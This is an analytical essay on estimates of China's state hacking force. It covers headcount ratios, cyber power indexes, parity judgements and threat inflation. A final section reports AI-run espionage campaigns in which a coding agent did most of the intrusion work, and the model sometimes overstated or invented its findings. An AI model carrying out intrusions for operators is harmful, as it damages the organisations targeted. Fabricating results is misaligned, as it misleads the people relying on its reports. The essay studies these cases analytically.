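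Reported cuts to the FBI's counterintelligence staff are disputed. In October 2026, NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* quoted five anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their posts and that several offices had halved the number of squads. They attributed this to the bureau's new focus on violent crime and immigration rather than to an order to cut counterintelligence. The FBI called the account false and said it had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. That number includes staff from other agencies and from state and local police, so the task forces could have grown while the FBI's own squads shrank.

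NPR also reported, citing two people, that more than 1,500 agents had left since January 2025. After new hiring, the net loss was more than 650, or about 5 percent of the agent posts in the bureau's 2024 budget request. Counterintelligence squads are not the cyber squads that Wray counted, but if the cyber programme had shrunk by the same 5 percent, his ratio of 50 to one would now be almost 53 to one. If only 55 percent of its posts were filled, a ratio of 50 to one at full staffing would be 91 to one for the people at work.

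The number of Chinese hackers is the same in both of these examples. Only the American half of the ratio changes:

new ratio = old ratio ÷ (1 − share of American staff lost)

A 10 percent loss of American staff raises any ratio of Chinese to American staff by 11 percent, and a loss of half doubles it. The higher ratio means more work for each remaining American, but it doesn't reflect lost experience. Replacing a veteran with a new agent leaves the headcount unchanged, but the new agent has to start from scratch, as one of NPR's sources pointed out.

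Poor records make changes in federal cyber staffing hard to track outside the Defense Department. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found that most federal agencies lacked good information about the cyber staff in their component offices, so an apparent fall in staff numbers could come from a change in how agencies count them.

The United States may also add people. Rudd, who commands Cyber Command and directs the NSA, told the Senate in April 2026 that his forces were ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He mainly proposed better training and longer specialisation, so that the command could "overmatch quantity with quality". Rudd had a reason to describe his forces as too small, since he was speaking to the committee that authorises them, but he did not cite a Chinese headcount.

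In June 2026, a commission organised by CSIS proposed a separate military service for cyber operations. It would start with about 20,000 active-duty troops, 3,500 to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. Comparing the PLA's 60,000 with this service instead of the Cyber Mission Force would lower the ratio from ten to one to two to one. Much of that drop would come from relabelling, because many of the new service's members would presumably already be doing the same work in the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marines. US cyber capacity might fall at first. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that a new service would need up to 18 months to begin operating, and some former Cyber Command officials argue that setting it up would disrupt the existing force.

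## National cyber power rankings and judgements of parity

Staff numbers and budgets leave out much of what makes a country good at hacking, such as the quality of its exploits. Researchers have therefore also ranked countries by their overall "cyber power", and in 2026 two assessments treated China as the equal of the United States in at least some respects. These rankings depend mostly on factors other than the number of hackers a country has, so a high place does not necessarily mean that a country has many of them.

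### How an index turns a country into a number

A composite index combines many measurements into one score. Its makers decide what the score should reflect, choose indicators, put them on a common scale, give each a weight and add up the weighted values. Each of these choices can change the ranking.

A common way to rescale an indicator is the min-max method:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

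Suppose an index counted hackers, and the countries in it had between 0 and 60,000. A country with 15,000 would score 0.25. If the top country doubled its force to 120,000, it would still score 1, but the country with 15,000 would drop to 0.125 without losing anyone.

The next table shows how the weights affect two invented countries. Country A has better hackers, while country B is more determined to use the ones it has.

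| | Capability | Intent | Score if capability counts for 70 percent | Score if capability counts for 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

A ranks first when capability counts for more than about 57 percent of the score, and B ranks first when it counts for less. Neither weighting is wrong, since war planners might care more about capability and a company worried about a break-in this year might care more about intent.

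### The Belfer index

Harvard's Belfer Center has published one of the most detailed indexes. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) and *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) each scored 30 countries and ranked the United States first and China second. S&P Global (2022) called the index biennial. The 2022 edition predates the PLA's creation of the Cyberspace Force.

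The index starts from the aims governments pursue by cyber means. The 2020 edition listed seven: watching domestic groups, strengthening defences, controlling information, collecting foreign intelligence, growing domestic industry, destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure, and shaping international rules and technical standards. The 2022 edition added an eighth, amassing wealth, for example through ransomware. Several of these aims need no hacking, since running public awareness campaigns counts as strengthening defences and joining technical working groups counts as shaping standards.

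For each aim, a country gets one score for intent and another for capability. The researchers judged intent from national strategies, officials' statements and the operations that others had attributed to the country. They measured capability with 27 indicators in 2020 and 29 in 2022, using public data and min-max rescaling. They describe intent as equivalent to a weight, so in simplified form the calculation is:

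country's score = average, over all the aims, of (intent × capability)

If the invented countries had only one aim, A would score 0.45 and B 0.54, so B would win.

This helps explain some large jumps between the two editions. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th because its intent rank went from 16th to 3rd, while its capability rank stayed steady. South Korea rose from 16th to 7th in the same way. Iran rose from 22nd to 10th, partly because it did well on the newly added aim of amassing wealth. Voo and colleagues warn that a change in rank reflects the public data on every country and does not mean that a country's power has grown or shrunk in absolute terms.

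China's second place also depends on which aims are counted. In 2022 it ranked first for domestic surveillance and for growing its industry, second for foreign intelligence, and third for destructive attacks, behind the United States and Russia. The United States was ahead of China on five of the eight aims and behind on three. A ranking based only on surveillance and commercial gain would put China first, while one based only on foreign intelligence and destructive attacks, the aims closest to what most people mean by state hacking, would put the United States first.

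### The data behind the offensive scores

To judge how well countries carry out attacks, the 2020 edition used a tracker of cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It scored attacks as a yes or no, so a crude attack counted as much as a sophisticated one. The 2022 edition added a second list, from CSIS, of incidents that cost more than $1 million, and also gave credit to countries whose operations served several aims.

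Voo and colleagues acknowledge that they still could not measure how sophisticated the attacks were. They add that measuring this would not have settled which country was most capable, because some aims need only simple methods. The bigger problem is that both lists contain only operations that someone detected and publicly attributed. Russia moved ahead of Britain in 2022 largely because more of its operations had been reported. If Russia's hackers had hidden their work better, its rank might have been lower.

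The researchers also expect the index to rank secretive states too low, and they suspect that China, Israel, Iran and North Korea deliberately hide what they can do. The clearest example is Israel, which came 19th in 2022, one place below New Zealand, although in 2020 they had listed it among five countries often called cyber superpowers. They found so little reliable data on North Korea in 2020 that they asked experts to estimate its capabilities.

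It is unclear whether these problems push China's rank up or down. China hides its staff and budgets, which would lower its scores. But Western security companies publish a great deal about Chinese intrusions and probably much less about American ones, which would raise China's offensive scores relative to the United States.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in a blog post, *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020), that people should argue over the index's criteria and method, but that he was glad someone had started the conversation. He later commented on a draft of the 2022 edition. Older indexes cover hacking less fully. According to Voo and colleagues, a 2011 index by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton left out offensive capability, and a United Nations agency's index covers only domestic resilience, as assessed by the member states themselves.

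### The three tiers of the International Institute for Strategic Studies

In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) assessed 15 countries in prose and sorted them into three tiers, without numerical scores. The chapter on Britain in its report, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, for example, calls the country "a highly capable cyber state" and then describes its strengths. According to OODA Loop, a security news and analysis site, the institute considered seven categories: strategy and doctrine, governance and command, cyber-intelligence capability, digital strength and dependence, security, global leadership and offensive capability.

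The United States was alone in the top tier. The second tier consisted of China, Russia and five American allies, according to Breaking Defense (2021). The third tier included Iran, North Korea and Vietnam, although the Belfer index ranked Vietnam 8th and Iran 10th a year later.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US the Only Top Tier Cyber-power* reports that the institute expected China to need at least another ten years to rival the United States, and that it blamed China's poor security and weak intelligence analysis. Neither weakness concerns the number of hackers. China could have had by far the world's largest hacking force and still been in the second tier, because the first tier required strength in every category. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, however, reported from the same study that China might soon move up from the second tier because of its growing digital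 infrastructure.

The institute thought that American offensive capability was "probably more developed than that of any other country" but that its full potential remained "largely undemonstrated", so outsiders cannot fully verify the American lead. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* criticised the study for not setting out its assumptions and noted that the United States, the only country in the top tier, had still suffered some of the most notable cyber attacks. The first criticism is stronger, since a country can be excellent at hacking others and still be easy to hack. But the institute counted security as one of its seven categories, so such attacks do weaken the case for putting the United States alone at the top.

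Williams (2021) read the two rankings together in *Evaluating China's Road to Cyber Super Power*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and concluded that the United States would probably keep its lead for another five to ten years. He expected China to become a peer only in the long term, partly because it had too few trained people. He also wrote that both rankings put China in the second tier, but the Belfer index has no tiers.

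### Beecroft's reply

Nick Beecroft of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace responded to the institute's study after the Financial Times reported that China's cyber power was at least a decade behind America's. *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021) called the study valuable but gave several reasons not to find the headline reassuring.

His first reason was that a country with a capability still has to use it, with a sensible strategy and in ways whose benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He compared rankings to boxers' measurements before a fight, which don't decide who wins.

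His second objection was that China has different aims. It prefers to stay below open confrontation, and it treats cyberspace as part of a wider contest over information, which includes controlling what its own citizens see. A comparison built around American aims would therefore miss some of China's strengths. The Belfer index partly avoids this problem because it scores domestic surveillance and control of information separately.

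The last reason is the hardest to answer. China collects a lot of stolen data and access that may become useful only years later, so a ranking made at one point in time cannot show what the hacking was worth. Beecroft expected the effects to become clear only over the next decade or longer. This does not mean that China is stronger than its ranking suggests, because much of the stolen data may never be useful, and the delay makes it just as hard to prove that China is ahead.

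### The Dutch judgement of parity

The claim that China has caught up gained official support in April 2026, when the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) concluded in its public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), that China was now probably equal to the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

The service disclosed some of its reasons. It wrote that the PLA's 2024 reorganisation had brought technical capabilities together, which let Chinese hackers keep changing their tools and infrastructure and respond quickly to new opportunities. It also thought China could now combine hacking with military operations more effectively. The hackers used zero-days and quickly exploited flaws that others had published, with help from a wide network of companies and research institutes. In 2025 the service found that several parts of one PLA unit were competing to find flaws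 in the same type of network edge device. The Record's *China cyber capabilities match US, Dutch intel says* noted that such details about PLA units had not previously appeared in public Western intelligence reports.

None of this measures headcount. The first reason is an improvement that needs no extra staff, much like the savings Costello expected from pooling the PLA's tools. The detail about competing teams is harder to interpret. If three teams look for flaws in the same router, competition may make them faster, but the PLA may also be paying three teams for one result. A foreign agency that counted all their members would then overestimate what the unit could produce.

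A judgement of parity requires evidence about both countries, and the Dutch service published none about the United States. As an allied service, it may know more about American capability than the public does, but presumably not everything. If the Americans hide more of their capability than the Chinese do, the two countries will look closer than they are. The service also thinks that defenders probably detect only a limited part of China's operations against Dutch interests, so its view of Chinese capability is incomplete too.

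Nobody outside the service can check the reasoning behind its parity judgement. In June 2026 the Dutch parliament's defence committee sent the defence minister written questions about the annual report. The published exchange, the Vaste commissie voor Defensie's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), contains questions about Chinese espionage but none about parity. Members asked for the assumptions behind the service's estimate of how quickly Russia could rebuild its forces, and the minister declined to give them, arguing that the details could harm national security. The minister would probably have given the same answer to a question about the assumptions behind the parity judgement.

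The service has an interest in how the public sees the threat, since its director used the foreword to call for a new intelligence law. That does not make the judgement wrong, and the word "probably" suggests some care. But news outlets dropped qualifications when they repeated the claim. The Record's headline omitted "probably" and "offensive". SC Media's *Chinese, US cyber capabilities reportedly on par* included "offensive" in its text but not in its headline.

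The Dutch service's judgement doesn't directly contradict the institute's 2021 forecast, because the service assessed only offence and the institute assessed overall cyber power. The two assessments differ more clearly on offence, where the institute thought the United States was probably ahead. Either China closed that gap within five years or one of the judgements was wrong.

### Shah's four components

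Nikita Shah's May 2026 commentary for CSIS cites the Dutch judgement and goes further, arguing that China is a peer competitor of the United States and "even outpaces" it in some areas, including offensive operations. She presents the Dutch finding as unsurprising in that light, although an equal footing is a weaker claim than a lead.

Her case covers sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. On sophistication, she describes Chinese break-ins at the U.S. Treasury, the National Guard and critical infrastructure companies. She points out that two years after Salt Typhoon's intrusions became known, the United States still could not say with confidence that the hackers had left its telecoms networks. Another group, Volt Typhoon, got into American military installations overseas, which could let China sabotage them in a war. She also mentions suggestions that China may have built an advanced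 AI system for finding software flaws several years ago, but gives no evidence for them.

On scale, she cites the training pipeline of "hundreds of thousands", private companies that hunt for flaws, and the law that makes them report what they find. She argues that this spread-out system can recover faster than the United States can disrupt it. On stealth, she cites attacks on edge devices, misuse of legitimate software already on a victim's network, and large covert networks that disguise traffic. On strategy, she argues that China has identified the systems Western societies depend on, especially telecoms, and organised its hacking around them. Its latest five-year plan also makes becoming a cyber superpower an explicit goal.

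Shah provides good evidence that China is a serious threat, but weaker evidence for her comparison with the United States, because she describes Chinese intrusions into American networks in detail and does not discuss American intrusions into Chinese ones. She does not score either country on the four components or explain how to combine them, so a reader could not use the framework to decide which country is ahead if China were stronger on scale and the United States on sophistication. She does caution against portraying China as invincible.

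### Whether a larger force would raise China's rank

Secretly doubling the number of people who hack for China would raise its score in the Belfer index only if the new recruits led to more publicly reported operations or showed up in other public data. Voo and colleagues give the number of military personnel as an example of what governments keep secret.

More hackers would improve China's standing in the institute's offensive category but would not fix the security weaknesses that helped keep it in the second tier. The Dutch service might notice an expansion, but it has not disclosed what would change its judgement.

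The rankings are also a poor guide to the size of a country's cyber apparatus, because small countries can rank highly. In 2020 the Netherlands ranked fifth in the Belfer index, ahead of France and Germany, which have several times as many people. A rank does not show the gap between countries either, since China would be second whether it was just behind the United States or far behind.

Only Shah's scale component concerns the number of people, and it describes a training pipeline rather than a standing force. China's second place in the Belfer index and parity in the Dutch sense would both be compatible with a force of 20,000 or 100,000.

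## Whether the threat is inflated or underestimated

The headcounts and rankings don't show conclusively how large or capable China's hacking force is, so skeptics of the published figures often ask who benefits from them. Almost everyone who describes the force in public has some reason to make it look bigger.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Wray gave his 50-to-1 ratio at a hearing on the FBI's budget, where the bureau had a financial reason to stress the threat. Agencies already faced suspicion on this point in 2011, when American counterintelligence officials called Chinese hackers the world's most active economic spies. Dark Reading's *Feds Cite Chinese Cyber Army Capability* noted then that observers sometimes accuse the government of inflating cyber threats, partly because agencies hope to run the country's defences and receive the funding for them.

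Security companies sell protection against the hackers they describe. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* of a "steady drumbeat of commercial hype" in which the threat is always getting worse. His complaint is more persuasive because he regards China as a serious danger.

Outsiders also cannot check secret evidence. Slowik (2024), a security researcher, explained in a conference talk that acting on intelligence tips off the hackers and that publishing it can end the surveillance that produced it. This is a good reason to say little, but an agency with poor evidence would publish the same thin summary as one with excellent evidence.

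Figures also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon* states that China's cyber programme is larger than "every other nation combined", although Wray had said every other major nation. It also changes his "at least 50 to 1" to a Chinese "effort" fifty times larger than the FBI's cybersecurity workforce, which leaves unclear whether the fifty refers to people or money.

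Some scholars think the alarm has distorted research too. *China and the Technology Gap* (2018), a book chapter that analyses all publicly attributed Chinese cyber incidents, argues that threat inflation crowds out evidence of stable and predictable behaviour. That evidence is itself limited because it leaves out incidents nobody had found.

### Lindsay's argument about stolen data

The most developed sceptical argument is Lindsay's (2015) in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*. Lindsay accepted that China was running aggressive espionage campaigns but doubted that it gained much from them, an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives.

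After a file is stolen, someone has to sort and translate it and get it to the engineers who need it, and those engineers must have the skills and machinery to build the product. Lindsay argued that China struggled to profit even from foreign data it had obtained legally, let alone from petabytes of stolen files. He thought the problem was worst for the most advanced products, such as fighter aircraft.

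If he was right, the number of hackers is a poor guide to the damage they do. Suppose hackers steal 100,000 documents a month and analysts can read 10,000. If twice as many hackers stole twice as many documents, the analysts would still read only 10,000. The extra theft would help only if it produced better documents and the analysts could pick them out.

Lindsay also thought the Chinese state was too fragmented and competitive to coordinate its military, police and regulators well. The i-Soon files, which leaked nine years later, partly support him, since dozens of bureaus bought similar products separately. But separate organisations can still share tools, as the four espionage groups that used the same Chrome exploits did. Disrupting one of them leaves the others working.

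He judged the military more harshly, seeing "little evidence of skill or subtlety" in its cyber operations. Damaging physical equipment is difficult even for experienced American operators, because it takes careful testing, planning and detailed intelligence. The PLA was rigidly hierarchical and had no wartime experience with complex information systems.

In Brenner and Lindsay's *Debating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, Joel Brenner doubted that these conclusions applied short of full-scale war and objected that Lindsay had not discussed lower-level conflict. Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, largely agreed with Lindsay but pointed out that China might cause serious problems for the United States without catching up with it.

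Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument about stolen designs in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They argued that the growing complexity of weapons and changes in how countries produce them had made the best ones harder to imitate, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Their cases were the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019).

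The difficulty of copying a fighter jet from stolen designs has little bearing on other uses of hacking. A police bureau only has to read a dissident's stolen email, and a military unit that plants malware in a power company doesn't need a factory to copy anything.

### Beijing's account of Volt Typhoon

The Chinese government goes much further than Lindsay. It mainly disputes the claim that Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure to prepare for wartime sabotage. On 15 April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published *Volt Typhoon* (2024), which accused American agencies and companies of inventing the story to get money from Congress. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, repeated the accusation that day, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

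The centre's technical argument starts from 29 malicious files that Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had linked to Volt Typhoon. The centre found 13 of them on VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, and traced those to five internet addresses. All five also appeared in a security company's report on Dark Power, a ransomware gang. The centre concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group.

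This is weak evidence. The centre acknowledged that the five addresses were linked to many other attacks. An address that common may belong to a widely used service that ordinary computers contact, in which case it would not identify the attacker. The centre also noted that both groups used legitimate tools already on the victim's computer, a technique known as living off the land, but it had called this technique popular.

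The dates don't fit well either. The security company first saw Dark Power attack in January 2023, while Microsoft dated Volt Typhoon's activity to mid-2021, according to Check Your Fact's *Beijing Claims ‘Volt Typhoon’ Is A US Disinformation Campaign* (2024). A gang that leaves ransom notes also wants its victims to notice it, whereas Microsoft had stressed how hard Volt Typhoon worked to stay hidden.

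The centre had a stronger case when it complained that neither Microsoft nor the five governments had explained how they connected the group to the Chinese state. It also searched for links between their files and those in a December 2023 report by Lumen, an American network operator, and found none. Lumen had tied Volt Typhoon to a network of hijacked routers mainly because the techniques and devices looked similar.

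The centre also argues that American agencies promoted the threat to win funding. On 31 January 2024 the heads of four American cyber agencies warned a House committee about Volt Typhoon, five days before the president's budget request was due. The eventual request included a 10 percent increase in civilian cybersecurity spending, to $13 billion. The timing is suggestive, but Microsoft and the five governments had named the group eight months earlier, and four of those governments do not depend on Congress for their budgets. The proposed increase for CISA was $103 million, or less than 4 percent, and the FBI sought far fewer new cyber positions than the year before.

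In April 2024 the centre attributed Volt Typhoon to real criminals. In October, China Daily (2024) reported on the centre's third study, which called Volt Typhoon a "political farce" staged by the American government. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* interprets the October study as an attempt to stir up the American debate over Section 702, a surveillance law, and to help remove Microsoft products from Chinese government systems. SentinelOne sells security software, so it has a stake too. So does Qihoo 360, the militia host under American sanctions, whose security arm helped issue the centre's second study in July 2024.

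No disinterested party has publicly examined the intrusions, but the people who describe them have different interests. In January 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had deleted the malware from hundreds of routers with court authorisation. According to Ivanov (2026), a personal website and therefore a weak source, the industrial security company Dragos found that the hackers had spent about 300 days inside one American utility. The same page quotes Dragos's chief executive as saying that nobody will ever find some of the group's footholds.

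The budget theory is hardest to reconcile with what NSA officials said in 2025. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* reports that they described the campaign as a failure because defenders had removed the hackers. An agency that had invented the group to frighten Congress would have little reason to announce the group's defeat, although the officials may have wanted credit for it. There is good evidence that the intrusions happened, but claims about how many remain and what the hackers meant to do with them depend much more on evidence that governments and companies have not made public.

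### Reasons to think China is underrated

Detected intrusions are only a minimum count, as the earlier model of detection showed. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, among the most serious Chinese operations, both ran for years before anyone detected them, according to Ciaran Martin. An analyst who assessed China from public evidence at the start of 2023 would have missed both.

Some organisations have reason to understate the threat rather than exaggerate it. A company that has lost its customers' data gains little by announcing it, and an agency that was supposed to stop the hackers may prefer to say it has defeated them.

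Assessments can also go out of date quickly. Martin describes Chinese hacking until about 2013 as noisy, clumsy and easy to spot, though only after the event. In his account, it changed because Xi Jinping centralised the hacking organisations, the Obama administration pressed China into a 2015 agreement to restrain commercial theft, and Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA showed Beijing how far ahead the Americans were. A third phase began in about 2020, with more strategic targets and preparations for sabotage. Analysts who wrote before 2015 were therefore describing a force that was about to change. By 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was calling China's cyber-espionage increasingly sophisticated, citing its use of software flaws and break-ins through third parties.

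Ferren and colleagues, in their September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude that China's cyber apparatus now rivals that of the United States in sophistication, scale and strategic alignment. They say China has spent a decade getting into American water, energy, telecoms and transport systems. They argue that American operations have disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. In a separate commentary, Ferren calls Chinese operators "ever-present" and highly resilient to disruption.

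"Rival" is close to the Dutch service's judgement of probable parity, but it covers scale as well as offensive skill. Ferren and colleagues also say that the United States and its companies have limited insight into the scope and methods of Chinese hacking. If so, any comparison of scale relies on assumptions about activity that nobody has seen. Martin, who is equally worried about underestimating China, still ranked the United States first "by some distance" in 2025.

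Undetected intrusions are a reason to distrust low estimates of Chinese activity, but they cannot support any particular number of hackers.

### How four past claims turned out

Some claims from both sides are now old enough to check. They concern how many hackers China has, how skilled they are, and what their work achieves.

According to the 2010 account, China had 180,000 cyberspies, more than 150,000 of them private-sector experts. The i-Soon leak confirmed that private companies hack for the Chinese state, but it makes 150,000 hard to believe as a count of working hackers. That many people would fill 1,500 companies the size of i-Soon, at 100 employees each, or about 48 in each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level jurisdictions. i-Soon ranked among Sichuan's top 30 information security companies in 2021, so the average province is unlikely to have 48 that large working entirely for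 the state. The 150,000 may have included reserves.

The opposite error was to underestimate China's skill. In 2011 Desmond Ball of the Australian National University wrote that China was "condemned to inferiority" in information warfare, probably for several decades, according to Dark Reading. He found that Chinese hackers used only rudimentary malware, and he saw no evidence that they could covertly steal critical data. Two years later Mandiant exposed years of theft by APT1, some of it already under way when Ball wrote. In 2015 the American government discovered that Chinese hackers had taken sensitive records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office. Ball may have accurately described the hackers he knew about, but crude hackers are the easiest to catch, so he may not have known about the more skilled ones.

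His forecast that China would be inferior is harder to call wrong, because it compares China with other countries. Martin's ranking would still support it in 2025, but the Dutch judgement would not.

Lindsay's 2015 remark that the PLA lacked skill and subtlety has not held up well. Martin attributes Volt Typhoon to the PLA's cyber unit, and the group's hackers hid by behaving like ordinary network users. Lindsay could have been right at the time, since Microsoft traced the group's activity back only to mid-2021. But his warning that a disruptive attack is difficult remains untested, because China has not used Volt Typhoon's access to attempt one.

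It helps to separate skill from effect. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) explains that Salt Typhoon gave China useful intelligence at once, while any effects of Volt Typhoon are held for later use. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of getting into American energy, nuclear and water systems. By February 2025 Russia did not appear to have used that access to cause damage, even after it invaded Ukraine. The intrusions showed skill but have so far had no effect that outsiders can see.

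The fourth claim concerned only effect. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, feared that cyber-espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", a warning that Gilli and Gilli answered in The Washington Post. Later indictments support the claim that China stole a great deal, but prosecutors can charge someone with theft without showing that a factory ever used the files. The owner of a copied design also still has it, and loses money when a competitor builds a product from the copy. If the design cost $100 million, the loss could be far below that or, if the owner loses a whole market, far above it. Nobody has shown that the thefts produced a transfer on the scale Alexander feared, and the work on stealth fighters suggests that the gains were smallest where the technology was most advanced.

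However, Salt Typhoon counts against Lindsay's doubts about effect. The hackers picked out the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance from an enormous quantity of telecoms data, so the volume did not stop them from finding what they wanted. Finding a known phone number in call records requires only an ordinary search, though Shah, in her commentary for CSIS, takes their success as a sign that they were using large language models.

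Four claims are a small sample, but the first two errors may have supported each other. An analyst who believes that Chinese hackers are crude has to explain how they steal so much, and the obvious explanation is that there are a vast number of them. More skilled hackers could steal the same amount with fewer people.

### A rule for grading estimates

Readers can judge an estimate by who made it, what it counts, what evidence it uses, and what interest the source has in the result. If the first three are public, the estimate deserves a high grade even when the source has something to sell, because readers can repeat the work. If the evidence is secret, the source's interest matters more. A figure that suits the source should lose a grade, and a statement against the source's interest should gain one. If nobody knows who did the counting, the figure should get the lowest grade, however often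 people have repeated it.

| Estimate | Who counted | What | Evidence | Stake | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,264 people in U.S. Defense Department cyber units | GAO | Everyone assigned to 434 organisations | Questionnaires and figures from the units | Little, since it audits the department | High |
| 2,000 people in one Shanghai building | Mandiant | Office capacity | Public records and photographs | Sells security services | Medium |
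| "At least 50 to 1" | FBI | Undefined "Chinese hackers" | Secret | Was asking for funding | Low |
| Up to 60,000 PLA cyber personnel | Unknown, repeated by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | People who "could support" cyber warfare | None published | Unknown | Lowest |
| "Hundreds of thousands" in the talent pipeline | Unknown, published by CSIS | Undefined | None given | None obvious | Lowest |

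The grades measure how far a reader can check a figure, so a figure with a low grade could still be close to the truth. Mandiant's estimate loses a grade because the company did not publish the floor space it assumed per person.

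## How AI-assisted intrusion changes what a headcount means

Every estimate so far assumes that a hacker does a roughly fixed amount of work. If software takes over most of that work, even an accurate headcount would be a poor guide to how many networks a state can break into. The best-documented sign of such a change is a hacking campaign that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state.

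### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model run commands and carry out long technical tasks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it labelled GTG-1002 was using the tool against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored.

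Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. The model did most of the rest, including sorting stolen data by its likely intelligence value. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

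The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by listing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic did not estimate how many people took part. It could see accounts and requests, but these do not show how many operators were behind them. It also found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term work.

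### How much weight the 80 to 90 percent can bear

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's estimate, because the company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. The estimate relied partly on the pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations a second, too fast for people typing commands. That is good evidence that software was running much of the attack, but it does not establish the AI's share of the work, which depends on what is counted. Counting requests would put that share close to 100 percent, but counting decisions would put it much lower.

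Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for cyber defence and used the case to recommend that use. But it gained little by reporting that hackers had misused its product and that the product had fabricated results, so those admissions deserve more trust than the percentage.

Google's findings suggest that GTG-1002 was unusual. In February 2026 CyberScoop reported that, in nearly all the cases the company described, state-sponsored hackers used Google's Gemini model as one tool among many, for work such as research and routine tasks. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. Yet in September Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). An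 allegedly China-linked group had tried to use Gemini to build an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion, but Google disabled the assets involved before the group got any further.

Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* gives a narrower version of Google's September finding, that nobody had seen fully autonomous use of zero-days against live targets. Neither version contradicts Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent, because people still made the main decisions in GTG-1002, but both are reasons not to apply that figure to every Chinese hacker.

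### Two students in Changsha

A later case is less clearly linked to the state but complicates headcount estimates more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, Hunan province, who targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

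The group ran several projects in parallel, and some continued while its members were away. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule to collect public documents, including military doctrine and American government contract notices. One automated research project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though any of these suspected flaws may turn out to be useless. If even a few of them worked reliably, AI would be easing the shortage of elite researchers who can find and exploit such flaws.

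Anthropic called the operation espionage and thought the collection matched state priorities, but it did not say that the state directed the group. The group used AI against targets worldwide, while its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign-intelligence unit. Leaving students out of the total, as the first section did, is riskier now that AI lets two undergraduates help run an operation on a scale that once suggested a professional team.

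Anthropic also describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone with AI, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

### How far AI multiplies one operator

Suppose an intrusion takes an operator 100 hours and AI does 80 of them. The operator can then finish five intrusions in the time that one used to take. If *s* is the share of the work done by AI, and the operator's time is the only limit:

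multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

AI-run attempts may also fail more often than an operator's own. If they succeed half as often, the multiplier halves.

| Share of work done by AI | Multiplier | Multiplier if AI-run attempts succeed half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 80 percent | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 20 | 10 |

The multiplier on each operator's output rises steeply as AI's share of the work approaches 100 percent. It is five at the bottom of Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 percent and ten at the top. At 50 percent it is two, so halving the success rate cancels the gain.

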